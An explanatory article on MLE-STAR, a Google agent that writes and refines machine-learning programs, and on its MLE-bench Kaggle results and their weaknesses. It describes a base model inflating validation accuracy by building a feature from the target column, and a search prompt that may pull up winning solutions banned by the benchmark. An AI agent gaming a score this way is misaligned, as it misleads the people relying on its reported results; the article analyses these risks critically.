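# MLE-STAR: Google's 2025 agent for machine-learning engineering

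## Background: agents that build models, and the Kaggle benchmark that scores them

MLE-STAR is a software agent for machine-learning engineering, the work of turning a dataset and a goal into a trained, tested model. Given a task description and data, it has a large language model write a training program, runs the program, and uses the score to guide the next revision. Researchers at Google Cloud and the South Korean university KAIST developed it and posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2025. Yoon and Nam (2025) described the system and announced the release of its code in *MLE-STAR*, a post of 1 August 2025 on Google's research blog. The conference version, by Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) and also titled *MLE-STAR*, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The code runs on Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit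 for building agents, and Google intends it for research only. It is in Google's *Agent Development Kit (ADK) Samples* repository, which has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a notice that the samples are for demonstration, not production.

An agent of this kind has two parts. The base model is the language model inside it, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scaffold is everything else, including the prompts, loops, tools and checks. MLE-STAR is a scaffold that can run with different base models. Either part can improve scores, so a comparison between two agents means little unless it specifies the base model and scaffold of each.

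### One small task, start to finish

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. One of its practice competitions, Spaceship Titanic, uses invented records of passengers on a damaged spaceship. *Kaggle Seminar Spaceship Titanic*, a page of notes that reproduces Kaggle's description of the data, lists columns for each passenger's age, destination, cabin, and spending at the spa and the food court. Another column records whether the passenger ended up in another dimension. Contestants see that column for two-thirds of the passengers and have to predict it for the remaining third, about 4,300 people, using the other columns.

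An engineer starts by cleaning the table, filling in missing ages with a value such as the median age. The cabin code combines deck, number and side of the ship in one string, so the engineer splits it into three columns, a step called feature engineering. The engineer then chooses a model, often some form of decision trees, and tunes its settings, or hyperparameters.

To find out whether any of this helps, the engineer holds back part of the labelled data, say a fifth, trains on the rest, and measures accuracy on the held-back part. This is the **validation score**. The **test score** is the accuracy on the 4,300 passengers whose answers only Kaggle has, and it decides the ranking. The two scores can differ by chance. A fifth of the labelled data is some 1,700 passengers, and at an accuracy near 80% the sampling error is about one percentage point. An agent that runs for a whole day can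 try a great many variants, and keeping the one with the highest validation score selects partly for luck, which does not carry over to the test score.

**Data leakage** does more damage. It occurs when the program uses information in training or preprocessing that would not exist at prediction time. For example, the program might build a new column partly from the answers themselves. Validation accuracy then rises sharply because the answers for the held-back passengers are available to build the column, but the test score collapses because the answers for the test passengers are not. A milder case is filling in missing ages with a median taken over training and test passengers together. Leakage is easy to miss because the program runs without an error message in both cases.

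An **ensemble** combines the predictions of several models, in the simplest case by averaging their probabilities. It helps when the models make different mistakes. An **ablation study** removes or changes one part of a system at a time to see how much each part contributes. If accuracy falls by two points without the cabin columns and by a tenth of a point without the age repair, the cabin columns are the better part to work on next.

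### Earlier ways to automate the work

Efforts to automate this routine are older than language models that write code. Most tools for automated machine learning, or AutoML, search for the best combination of models and settings from a list that developers supply. Amazon's AutoGluon relies less on search. As Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) explain in *AutoGluon-Tabular*, it trains six families of model in a preset order and is designed mainly to combine them well in an ensemble. It splits the training data into chunks and trains several copies of each model, leaving out a different chunk each time, so that every row gets a prediction from a copy that wasn't trained on it. Another layer of models takes those predictions and the original columns as input, and a weighted combination of the last layer's predictions gives the answer. In two popular Kaggle competitions, AutoGluon beat 99%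 of the human participants after four hours of training. The older approach can therefore work well, at least on tables. But it is limited to a preset list, so a person has to do any step specific to one dataset beforehand, such as extracting the deck from a cabin code.

General agents do not use such a list. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a platform whose default agent works much as a programmer does at a terminal. At each step, the base model receives the history of earlier actions and their results, and outputs a shell command, Python code or a browser instruction. The platform runs this in an isolated container and adds the result to the history. The cycle repeats until the model issues a command to finish. MLAB, the research agent from an earlier benchmark called MLAgentBench, also gives the base model a set of tools, including some for listing and inspecting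 files. In both designs, the model selects each action and determines when to stop.

AIDE, from the company Weco AI, takes those decisions away from the model. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat the whole program as the thing to optimise. Let *S* be the set of possible programs and *h(s)* the validation score of a program *s*. The agent then looks for

*s\** = arg max *h(s)*, over all *s* in *S*,

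that is, the program with the highest validation score. AIDE stores every program it tries in a tree, with its score and a link to the program it grew out of. A hard-coded rule picks the next move:

- While the tree has too few first attempts, the model drafts a new program from scratch.
- If a program has crashed and the chain of repairs is still short, the model debugs it.
- Otherwise the model improves a working program, usually the best one so far, by exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser, so that any shift in the score has a single cause.

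AIDE gives the model a summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which keeps the prompts short. When the budget runs out, AIDE returns the program with the highest *h*. On 16 tabular Kaggle competitions, it outscored 51% of human participants on average, compared with 35% for the AutoML tool H2O, though H2O had only ten minutes to search.

*DS-Agent* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) brings in outside knowledge. Its team collected winners' reports and top-ranked code from recent Kaggle competitions, had GPT-3.5 condense the code into plain-language insights, and stored the reports and insights in a case bank. For a new task, the agent retrieves the cases whose text most resembles the task description. The language model ranks them by likely usefulness, adapts the top one into an experiment plan, and writes and runs the code. The agent uses the result in the next ranking and adds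 successful programs to the bank. As Guo and colleagues describe that last step, the agent judges success from predictions on the test set, which a contestant without test scores could not do. The bank covered text, time series and tables, the three kinds of data in the team's own 30 tasks, so a task with photographs or sound recordings would need new cases first.

### How MLE-bench awards its medals

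Results on privately chosen tasks are hard to compare. In October 2024 OpenAI released a shared benchmark, which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe in *MLE-bench*. They started with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, removed those organised by community members, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. Each competition had to require modern machine-learning skills, describe its task clearly and allow local grading, and at least two engineers checked each one they included. They chose 75 competitions for the benchmark and seven more for developers to practise on. The tasks range from identifying insults in online comments to detecting ink on scorched ancient scrolls.

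Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. They made exceptions where a tenth made no sense, as in the New York taxi-fare competition, which has 55 million training rows and fewer than 10,000 test rows. There they kept the original test size. They also checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. Agents still work under slightly different conditions from the people on the leaderboard, with less training data and newer tools, and Chan and colleagues concede in their 2025 conference slides that the comparison with humans is not like for like.

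An agent's test score earns a medal if it would have earned one on the competition's final human leaderboard. The cut-offs follow Kaggle's own and depend on the number of teams:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
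| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, gold goes to the top 14. The sliding scale is meant to make a medal represent a similar achievement in every competition, but bronze requires finishing in the top 40% of 90 teams and the top 10% of 2,000. MLE-bench applies the scale even to competitions where Kaggle gave no medals. Its main score is the medal rate, the share of runs that earn at least a bronze.

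In the standard setup, a run lasts up to 24 hours on one machine with a single mid-range graphics processor, an Nvidia A10. Each competition gets at least three runs because the same agent's results can vary widely. A checker tells the agent whether its submission file has the right format, but not how well it scores. The agent must train a model to make the predictions. It may not fill in answers from memory or look at other people's solutions, many of which are public on Kaggle and GitHub. The ban on looking at solutions matters more for agents that begin with a web search, as MLE-STAR does. OpenAI's tools scan the logs for rule-breaking and compare the submitted code with the 50 leading public notebooks for the competition. These checks cannot rule out contamination, the chance that the base model already saw the solutions in its training data. Chan and colleagues found no sign that contamination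 inflated GPT-4o's scores, but did not guarantee the same for later models.

One pass through the 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 hours of processor time, and the data fill 3.3 terabytes, so many teams run only MLE-bench Lite, the 22 competitions of low complexity, with 158 gigabytes of data. "Low" means that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time the models take to train. By Nam and colleagues' count, nine of the 22 are image classification, four are text classification and four use tables. The rest are audio tasks, text conversion tasks and one image-cleaning task. Running each competition three times makes 66 runs, so one medal changes the medal rate by about 1.5 percentage points. MLE-STAR's medal rate comes from this subset alone, although the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings attributes it to "the MLE-bench".

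The first results, from October 2024, are out of date, but they show how much a scaffold can matter. With GPT-4o as the base model, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of runs on the full benchmark, OpenHands in 4.4% and MLAB in 0.8%. Their rates of valid submissions were much closer (55%, 52% and 44%), so most of the difference lay in the quality of the models the agents built. The general agents tended to quit early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting for improvements until the 24 hours ran out. The base model also mattered, as AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview reached 16.9%, the best result of that first round. Extending the runs to 100 hours raised AIDE with GPT-4o to 11.8%, though the medal count sometimes fell along the way because AIDE doesn't always pick its best program.

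### Two faults in the earlier agents

AIDE thus became the leading agent, and MLE-STAR uses it as its main point of comparison. Nam and colleagues found two faults in earlier agents. The first is that they rely on the base model's existing knowledge, so they favour familiar methods over ones better suited to the task. Yoon and Nam give the example of scikit-learn, a standard Python library that agents default to for tabular data. DS-Agent is a partial exception because its case bank supplies outside knowledge, but people have to decide what goes into it.

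The second criticism is that the agents change the entire program at every step, and so move on to model choice or tuning before they have explored any one part, such as feature engineering, in depth. This is only partly true of AIDE. Each node of its tree is a complete script, but its instruction for an improvement is to make one small change. AIDE's search rule has no way to work out which part of the program to change, or to stay with that part for several attempts in a row. It can adjust the optimiser in one step and the cabin columns in the next without measuring whether either was the right part to work on. MLE-STAR's scaffold is built around that measurement, an ablation study that the agent runs on its own code.

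## How MLE-STAR works: web search, ablation studies, block-by-block refinement and ensembling

MLE-STAR first builds a working program, because an ablation study needs one to take apart. Like AIDE, it looks for the program *s* with the highest validation score *h(s)*. Nam and colleagues define *h(s)* to cover the whole process that produces the score, including splitting the data, training the model and measuring the result on the held-back part, so each program makes its own split. Two programs written from scratch may hold back different rows, in which case part of any gap between their scores comes from the rows rather than the models. One practical advantage of working block by block is that programs that differ in a single block normally share the same split.

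The scaffold gives the base model a series of roles, each with its own prompt. Nam and colleagues call these roles agents, though the same model fills all of them. Most prompts begin by telling the model it is a Kaggle grandmaster, the site's highest rank.

### A first program from the web

Nam and colleagues saw the preference for familiar methods even in a competition to classify toxic online comments, where language models proposed logistic regression, a simple statistical method. MLE-STAR therefore starts with Google Search. The retriever receives the task description and a request for four "recent effective models", each with a short piece of example code. The code is necessary because the base model may be unable to write a working program for a new model from its name alone. The prompt specifies models "to win the above competition" and does not exclude pages about that competition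 from the search.

The base model then writes a simple program for each of the four candidate models. It is not allowed to tune settings, build ensembles or load the test data yet. Each program has to print its validation score after a fixed phrase so that the scaffold can find it. If there are more than 30,000 training rows, the program uses a sample of 30,000 to save time. The New York taxi-fare competition has 55 million rows, so the sample includes about one row in 1,800, and the model that does best on it may not be the best on the full data.

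MLE-STAR sorts the four programs by score and takes the best as its starting point, *s*₀. The merger then adds the second-best model to *s*₀ and averages the predictions. If the new score is at least as high as the old one, the merged program becomes *s*₀ and the merger tries the third model. The procedure stops at the first merge that lowers the score. This saves time, but if the top two models combine poorly, MLE-STAR never tries the other two, although a weaker model that makes different mistakes can be a better partner in an ensemble.

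The retriever outputs only a model description with some code, so a person can write one by hand. Nam and colleagues did this for RealMLP, a recent neural network for tabular data that the search had not found, and MLE-STAR wrote a program that trained it. This shows that MLE-STAR can use a description written by a person, but they give no score, so it doesn't show whether the description improved the result. The example also shows that the search can miss a relevant model even when that model is public and has a ready-made Python package.

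### Choosing a block to improve

From here MLE-STAR runs two nested loops. The outer loop has four steps, and each step picks one code block, a section of the program that does one job, such as feature engineering. To choose it, the base model writes an ablation study, a script that switches off or alters two or three parts of the current program, one at a time, and prints the score for each version. The model receives summaries of earlier ablation studies, with an instruction to concentrate on parts they left out. The summariser then condenses the script's output, which often includes pages of training messages. The extractor reads the summary, copies out the block that seems to matter most, and drafts an initial plan of three to five sentences for improving it. It also receives the blocks chosen in earlier steps, with a request to try a different one.

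Nam and colleagues published the log of one such study on Spaceship Titanic. The program used LightGBM, a library that builds many small decision trees in sequence. The script tested three preparation steps:

- scaling, which gives the numerical columns a common mean and spread;
- one-hot encoding, which turns a category such as destination into a yes-or-no column for each possible value;
- imputation, which fills in missing values.

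The log lists 5,563 training rows, and the accuracies fit a validation set of 1,391, one-fifth of the total. That makes it possible to convert them into passengers:

| Version of the program | Columns used | Validation accuracy | Correct out of 1,391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26 | 0.8196 | 1,140 |
| Without scaling | 26 | 0.8102 | 1,127 |
| Without one-hot encoding | 7 | 0.7886 | 1,097 |
| Without imputation | 26 | 0.8196 | 1,140 |

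The summariser ranked one-hot encoding first and scaling second, and found that imputation had no significant effect. So the extractor should choose the block that prepares the categorical columns.

The second column of the table complicates this reading. Without one-hot encoding, the model used seven columns instead of 26. LightGBM sorts the values of each column into bins before training, and the total number of bins fell from 1,647 to 1,609. The difference of 38 is exactly the number of bins that 19 yes-or-no columns would use, at two bins each. So the categories seem to have been removed without being encoded another way. The study measured how much the categorical information is worth, not whether one-hot encoding is a good way to represent it. The result is still a useful hint about which part of the code to work on.

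The imputation result is less useful. The score matches the baseline to the sixteenth decimal place, and the number of bins is also the same, so the script most likely never removed the imputation. The summariser still treated the unchanged score as evidence about the imputation method.

The other difficulty is that validation scores are noisy feedback for agents of this kind, as Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé note in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026). With 1,391 rows, the sampling error of a single score is about one percentage point, or 14 passengers. Removing the scaler reduced the number of correct predictions by 13, which is within that error.

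This measure is a little crude, because both versions are tested on the same passengers and agree about most of them. Raschka (2018) presents McNemar's test as the better choice for such pairs in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*. The test uses only the rows that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are *d* such rows and neither version is really better, the difference in correct answers has a standard deviation of about √*d*. The published log has only totals, so *d* is unknown. If *d* were 100, a gap of 13 would be 1.3 standard deviations, which is well within chance. Even if *d* were 200, the gap of 43 for one-hot encoding would be about three standard deviations, so that effect is probably real.

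There is also good reason to expect no effect from scaling here. The scikit-learn documentation page *Importance of Feature Scaling* describes tree-based models as "(almost) not affected by scaling". A tree only checks whether a value lies above or below a threshold, and scaling moves the values and the threshold together. In a mailing-list reply in *scikit-learn Digest, Vol 43, Issue 38*, Gramfort (2019) points out that small shifts can still happen because trees put the threshold midway between two neighbouring values, and some kinds of rescaling do not preserve midpoints. Standard scaling does preserve them, apart from rounding. The 13 passengers are therefore probably noise, although the summary lists the scaler as making a small positive contribution.

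The noise did no harm in this example because the largest effect was much larger than the noise. The risk is greater in later steps. The prompts direct each new study to parts that the agent has not yet examined, so if the influential parts come first, the remaining effects may be no larger than the sampling error. In that case, the agent picks a block more or less at random. It may also miss small but real effects. In a worked example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), McNemar's test has about a 25% chance of detecting a modest difference between two models with 500 test rows, and nearly 80% with 2,000. MLE-STAR runs no significance test, and the summary in the published example includes neither the number of validation rows nor a margin of error.

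Choosing the wrong block wastes one of the four outer steps but does not directly damage the program, since MLE-STAR keeps a change only if the score improves. Even a precise ablation study can point to the wrong block, because it measures how much the program would lose without a part, not how much a better version of that part would add. For example, a weak imputation method might contribute nothing now but have the most room for improvement.

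Nam and colleagues have some indirect evidence for the method. Averaged over the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, validation error fell most in the early refinement steps, which they attribute to the ablation studies helping the agent target the most influential blocks first. But most searches find the easy gains first, and choosing blocks at random could also produce a curve of that shape. Users who distrust the agent's choice of block can replace the ablation summary with written instructions that name the block.

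### Four plans for one block

Once the agent has a block, the inner loop tries four plans for it. The coder receives the block and the extractor's plan, *p*₀, and returns a rewritten block. MLE-STAR puts this in place of the original, leaves the rest of the program alone, and runs the result. The planner then proposes the next plan on the basis of the earlier ones and their scores. In the notation of the paper, with *cₜ* for the block chosen in outer step *t* and *sₜᵏ* for the program that results from plan *k*,

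*pₖ* = planner(*cₜ*, all earlier pairs of *pⱼ* and *h(sₜʲ)*), for *k* = 1, 2, 3.

After the fourth plan, the program with the highest score replaces the current program if it scores higher. The next outer step starts from whichever program is kept, so its ablation study examines any improved version and can produce different results from the last one.

The published plans for Spaceship Titanic, for example, all concern the cabin code, though they may come from a different run than the log above. The first plan creates a yes-or-no column for every deck and each side of the ship, keeps the cabin number as a number, and fills in missing values with the median. The second instead combines deck with side and deck with cabin number, and estimates missing cabin numbers from similar passengers. The third sorts the cabin numbers into low, medium and high, and combines those groups with deck and side.

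The planner and the coder receive only the block being refined, so they have to improve the cabin columns without seeing the code of the model that will use them. The planner also does not receive the plans and scores from earlier blocks. *MARS* (2026), which presents a later agent for the same kind of work, compares what each system keeps in memory. It lists "some previous plans, code and results" for MLE-STAR and all previous designs, scores and notes for AIDE.

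### Combining two solutions

MLE-STAR produces two finished solutions in parallel and then looks for the best way to combine them. As in the inner loop, the base model proposes a plan for the ensemble, implements it, receives the score and proposes another, for five rounds in total. MLE-STAR keeps the plan with the highest validation score.

In the published example, again from Spaceship Titanic, one solution uses LightGBM and the other uses AutoGluon, the older automated tool, so MLE-STAR can use such tools as components. The first plan averages the probabilities from the two solutions. Another tries eleven weightings on a held-back fifth of the data and keeps the most accurate.

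A third plan trains a small logistic regression to combine the two sets of predictions, a technique called stacking. As written, the plan is flawed because it trains the combining model on predictions for the same data the two solutions were trained on. Those predictions are more accurate than they would be for new passengers, so the combining model may give too much weight to whichever solution memorised more. AutoGluon's own layered ensemble avoids this by leaving rows out of training. An ensemble plan can sound expert and still have a flaw like this, so it needs a trustworthy validation score to judge it.

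With these settings, MLE-STAR picks the best-scoring program from as many as 51. Each solution involves four candidate programs, up to three merged ones and 16 refinements, or 23 in all. Two solutions make 46 if both go through the full process, and five ensembles bring the total to 51. (The formula in the main text allows a sixth ensemble, but the pseudocode in the appendix does not.) The eight ablation studies train another 16 to 24 altered versions, which guide the search but cannot be selected themselves. A complete run took 14.1 hours on average, compared with 15.4 for AIDE. If the 51 programs ran one after another and nothing else took any time, each would have about 17 minutes. This helps to explain the sampling of 30,000 rows and the warnings in several prompts against long searches for the best settings.

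### Three checks on the code

A search that selects programs only by validation score will keep any program that raises the score, even a faulty one. MLE-STAR has three modules that catch some of these faults.

When a program crashes, the **debugger** gives the base model the program and the error message and asks for a corrected version. It repeats this until the program runs or the attempts run out. If they run out, MLE-STAR goes back to the latest version that worked. Several prompts forbid the Python commands that let a program skip over an error, since the debugger relies on error messages.

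The data leakage checker examines every program before it runs. The base model extracts the block that prepares the data and checks whether information from the validation or test rows could influence training. If so, MLE-STAR prompts the model for a corrected block and swaps it in. In one example, the program had joined the training and test tables and filled in missing ages with the median across both. The corrected version calculates its statistics from the training rows only and applies them to the test rows.

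Nam and colleagues also show what can happen without the checker. In a run on Spaceship Titanic, a refinement raised validation accuracy by almost five percentage points, from 0.8188 to 0.8677, but lowered test accuracy by about seven, from 0.8033 to 0.7343. The base model had built a feature from the column it was supposed to predict. The search would likely favor such a change, because few legitimate improvements would raise validation accuracy as much.

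The demonstration makes a strong case for having a checker but gives little evidence of how well this one works. It covers one competition, and Nam and colleagues do not report how often the checker misses leakage or flags sound code. The checker also uses the same base model that wrote the faulty program, with a different prompt. It may detect a textbook error such as the shared median more easily than a leak spread over several blocks, especially as the correction step receives only the extracted block.

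The **data usage checker** deals with the opposite problem, a program that ignores information it should use. It runs once, comparing the initial program with the task description. In the demonstration, from a competition called nomad2018 about the properties of transparent conducting materials, Gemini 2.0 Flash had loaded only the main table and ignored the separate files that describe each material's crystal structure. After the check, the program read three vectors *a*, *b* and *c* from each file and used them to calculate a volume, |*a* · (*b* × *c*)|, as a new feature. The error fell by about 5%, from 0.0591 to 0.0559. Nam and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but they give no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the new feature.

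### From the best program to a submission

During refinement, the coder and the debugger are instructed to keep the 30,000-row limit. At the end, the model is prompted first to find the code that draws the sample, then to rewrite it to use all the training data. A final agent adds the code that loads the test set and writes the submission file. It is told that the program can also train on the validation rows, since they are no longer needed for validation.

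Training on the full dataset is a sensible last step because more data usually helps, and human contestants often do the same. But settings that worked on 30,000 rows may suit the full dataset less well. A program that trains on every labelled row also has none left for a final check, so MLE-STAR can submit a version of its best program that it has never scored.

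## What the medal results show, and what they leave unexplained

Nam and colleagues ran MLE-STAR on MLE-bench Lite with two base models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did 66 runs with each model, using three random seeds per competition. They also ran AIDE on Gemini 2.0 Flash and took the results for agents on other base models from OpenAI's repository.

| Scaffold and base model | Valid submission | Above human median | Gold medal | Any medal |
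|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 83.3% | 36.4% | 63.6% ± 6.0 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 63.6% | 30.3% | 43.9% ± 6.2 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.8% | 39.4% | 12.1% | 25.8% ± 5.4 |
| AIDE, o1-preview | 90.3% | 58.2% | 20.7% | 36.6% ± 2.6 |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 65.7% | 29.9% | 9.3% | 18.6% ± 1.4 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 71.2% | 16.7% | 6.1% | 12.1% ± 4.0 |
| MLAB, GPT-4o | 63.6% | 7.6% | 1.5% | 6.1% ± 2.9 |

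The figures after the ± sign are standard errors. They are smaller for AIDE on o1-preview and GPT-4o because OpenAI ran those with 16 and 36 seeds. MLE-STAR's best result is 42 medals, 24 of them gold, in 66 runs. That is 64% of runs, although the paper's abstract describes it as medals in 64% of the competitions. The 42 medals could come from as few as 14 competitions or from all 22.

### How much of the gain belongs to the scaffold

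Nam and colleagues say that MLE-STAR raised the medal rate from the top-performing baseline's 25.8% to 63.6%. The lower figure is AIDE on Gemini 2.0 Flash and the higher one is MLE-STAR on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so both the scaffold and the base model differ. The best baseline in their table, AIDE on o1-preview, reached 36.6%, but they left it out of the comparison.

When both agents use Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR's medal rate is 43.9%, compared with 25.8% for the other agent, or 29 medals compared with 17. Switching MLE-STAR to Gemini 2.5 Pro adds another 19.7 points, or 13 medals, so about half of the advertised gain comes from the base model. Part of that effect is visible in a competition to write a program that cleans up scans of dirty documents. MLE-STAR beat the median human in all three runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash but won no medals, while with Gemini 2.5 Pro it won two golds and a silver.

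Nam and colleagues did not run AIDE on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results don't show how much MLE-STAR's scaffold adds on that model. AIDE also improves with a better base model. Its medal rate on these 22 competitions roughly doubled between GPT-4o and o1-preview, so on Gemini 2.5 Pro it might have done much better than 25.8%. The scaffold could still add 18 points on the stronger model. It could add less if that model already makes good choices without the scaffold, or more if the model makes better use of the extra structure.

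Even the 18-point gap is uncertain. If all the runs are treated as independent, its standard error is about eight points and its 95% interval is roughly 2 to 34 points. This is only a rough estimate because runs on the same competition tend to succeed or fail together. The share of runs above the human median is stronger evidence, since it rises from 39.4% to 63.6% with the same base model, a gap of nearly three standard errors. MLE-STAR's scaffold therefore very probably helps, but we can't tell precisely how much from these data.

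MLE-STAR won more medals than AIDE partly because it produced more valid submissions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR produced 63 and AIDE produced 52. If AIDE had also produced 63 and won medals at its actual rate per valid submission, it would have won about 21 medals instead of 17. By that estimate, a third of MLE-STAR's 12 extra medals come from avoiding failed submissions and the rest from better models.

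Nam and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the base model on four competitions. It did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash on three and very slightly worse on the fourth, a whale-call recognition task. The scaffold therefore doesn't depend on Google's models, though four competitions are too few to rank the base models.

### Which parts of the method earned the gain

The only part that Nam and colleagues tested across all 22 competitions is the last one, where MLE-STAR combines two finished solutions. These results are for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

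| How MLE-STAR produced its final answer | Any medal | Medals in 66 runs | Gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 37.9% | 25 | 17 |
| The solution with the better validation score | 42.4% | 28 | 19 |
| A plain average of the solutions' predictions | 43.9% | 29 | 17 |
| An ensemble plan devised by the agent | 43.9% | 29 | 20 |

Most of the benefit comes from having a second solution, since keeping the better one accounts for three of the four extra medals. The agent's own ensemble plans, which take five rounds of writing and running code, win no more medals than a plain average. They win three more golds, which Nam and colleagues cite as evidence for their method, but a difference of three in 66 runs could easily be due to chance.

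Without any ensemble, MLE-STAR leads AIDE on the same base model by 12 points, or eight medals, which is about one and a half standard errors. Web search, ablation studies, block-by-block refinement and the three code checkers together account for at most this smaller lead, and their separate contributions are not yet known. Nam and colleagues report no run without web search, and none in which the agent picks its code block at random instead of by ablation study.

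The paper's evidence for web search is a count of the models each agent used for image classification. AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a network from 2015. MLE-STAR mostly chose newer designs such as EfficientNet and the Vision Transformer, and won medals in 37% of its image runs against AIDE's 26%. With nine image competitions and three seeds, that is 10 medals against 7, so image classification accounts for three of MLE-STAR's 12 extra medals. The other nine came from text, tables, audio and the remaining tasks, for which there is no count of the models used.

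The results also don't show whether the search itself made the difference. EfficientNet dates from 2019 and the Vision Transformer from 2020, so both were almost certainly covered in Gemini 2.0 Flash's training data. AIDE may have used ResNet because its prompts didn't ask for a list of strong recent models. Testing MLE-STAR with the same request but no search engine would separate the effect of asking for such models from the effect of searching for them.

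The evidence that the ablation studies help is even weaker. It consists of the large gains in the early refinement steps, but choosing blocks at random might also produce them.

### Tabular tasks and a larger machine

Nam and colleagues compared MLE-STAR with DS-Agent on four tabular tasks from DS-Agent's development, because its case bank is too limited for a comparison on all of MLE-bench Lite. Both agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash with five seeds. The AutoGluon results come from the DS-Agent paper.

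| Task and measure | AutoGluon | DS-Agent | MLE-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media campaign cost (error, lower is better) | **0.2707** | 0.2964 | 0.2911 |
| Wild blueberry yield (error, lower is better) | 305 | 213 | **163** |
| Spaceship Titanic (accuracy) | 0.8044 | 0.7982 | **0.8091** |
| Enzyme substrate (ranking score, higher is better) | 0.8683 | 0.8727 | **0.9101** |

MLE-STAR beats DS-Agent on all four tasks and AutoGluon on three. Nam and colleagues describe the margin over AutoGluon as high, which is fair for the blueberry and enzyme tasks but not for Spaceship Titanic, where it is under half a percentage point. AutoGluon clearly beats MLE-STAR on the media campaign task, and an older version of DS-Agent with GPT-3.5 does better still, at 0.2702. The smaller differences are hard to interpret without a spread across the five seeds. The results suggest that a standard tool with a preset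 list of models remains competitive on ordinary tables, with a fraction of the computing.

Hardware differences complicate the comparison with OpenAI's own runs. OpenAI produced its AIDE results on o1-preview and GPT-4o with its standard setup, a single 24-gigabyte A10 processor, and asks developers to report any departure from it. Nam and colleagues report that they mainly used a machine with eight 16-gigabyte V100s. They describe no separate machine for AIDE on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the comparison between MLE-STAR and AIDE on that model is probably fair in this respect.

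How much the hardware matters depends on the agent. When Chan and colleagues gave AIDE with GPT-4o a second A10, its medal rate on the full benchmark barely changed (10.2% instead of 8.7%, with a standard error of two points), and they found no attempt to use the extra processor in the logs they read. With no graphics processor, it reached 9.1%. By contrast, a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab estimates in *ScienceFlow* (2026) that its newer agent would lose almost seven points if it had one graphics processor per task instead of up to two. MLE-STAR develops two solutions in parallel and could plausibly benefit from a larger machine, but there is no run on a single A10 to check this.

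### Solutions in the training data and on the web

Public Kaggle solutions could inflate MLE-STAR's results if the base model reproduces them from its training data or the agent finds them during its web search.

Training data can inflate the scores of every agent that uses the same base model, so it is a poor explanation for the gap between MLE-STAR and AIDE when both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. But only MLE-STAR had web search. If the search found winning solutions, that would inflate the difference that Nam and colleagues attribute to their method.

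A run that used a page with a winning solution would also break MLE-bench's ban on viewing solutions online, even if the agent copied only the choice of model. MLE-STAR is prompted to search for models "to win the above competition", which encourages it to find such pages. Nam and colleagues neither describe a filter to keep Kaggle pages out of the results nor report which pages the searches returned. This doesn't prove that MLE-STAR broke the rule, since a search may return a general tutorial on image classification instead.

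Other teams have drawn the line more tightly. The Huawei team limited its agent's network access to software packages and publicly available pretrained models.

Nam and colleagues acknowledge the contamination risk and report a check for it. They paired 25 leading Kaggle discussion posts from seven competitions with MLE-STAR's final programs, making 75 pairs. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each program was just copied and pasted from the discussion, allowing only the answers "Novel" and "Same". Gemini labeled all 75 "Novel".

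This rules out little beyond wholesale copying. The check covers seven of the 22 competitions and only programs from Gemini 2.0 Flash, not the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs behind the 63.6%. A program would also pass if it used new code to average the same three networks as the winners, even though theLLM had copied the valuable part. Nam and colleagues don't report testing the judge on a program known to be copied, so its ability to detect one is unknown.

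Nam and colleagues do not report results from OpenAI's plagiarism tool, which disqualifies any submission more than 60% similar to a leading notebook. The tool would be a better test for copied code, but Chan and colleagues concede that reused strategies are hard to detect with any of these methods.

In a more informative experiment, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove the names, references to Kaggle and any text that was not strictly necessary. AIDE with GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of runs with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The researchers also measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition, using the probability it assigned to the text of the competition page and its most popular discussions, and found no link between familiarity and performance. Neither result transfers to a Gemini model. The disguised descriptions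 would still be a particularly good test for MLE-STAR, because they would make it harder both for the base model to recall a solution and for the search engine to find one.

### Faulty competitions and coarse medals

OpenAI lists known faults in MLE-bench, and five of the affected competitions are in the Lite set. The worst is random-acts-of-pizza, in which contestants predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded. One column gives the username of the person who donated the pizza, if known, which reveals the outcome and makes a perfect score trivial. OpenAI recommends dropping this competition. The sample submission for another competition, on catheter placement in X-rays, lacks some columns. In the other three, two tabular practice competitions and one on toxic comments, the top score is very close to the median.

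The leak can't have distorted MLE-STAR's result much. Without the three pizza runs, its best medal rate would be between 61.9% (if all three had won medals) and 66.7% (if none had). To avoid invalidating the existing leaderboard, OpenAI has postponed the repairs until the benchmark's second version, which it has announced as upcoming. Research as late as October 2026 still uses the original competitions, including the pizza one.

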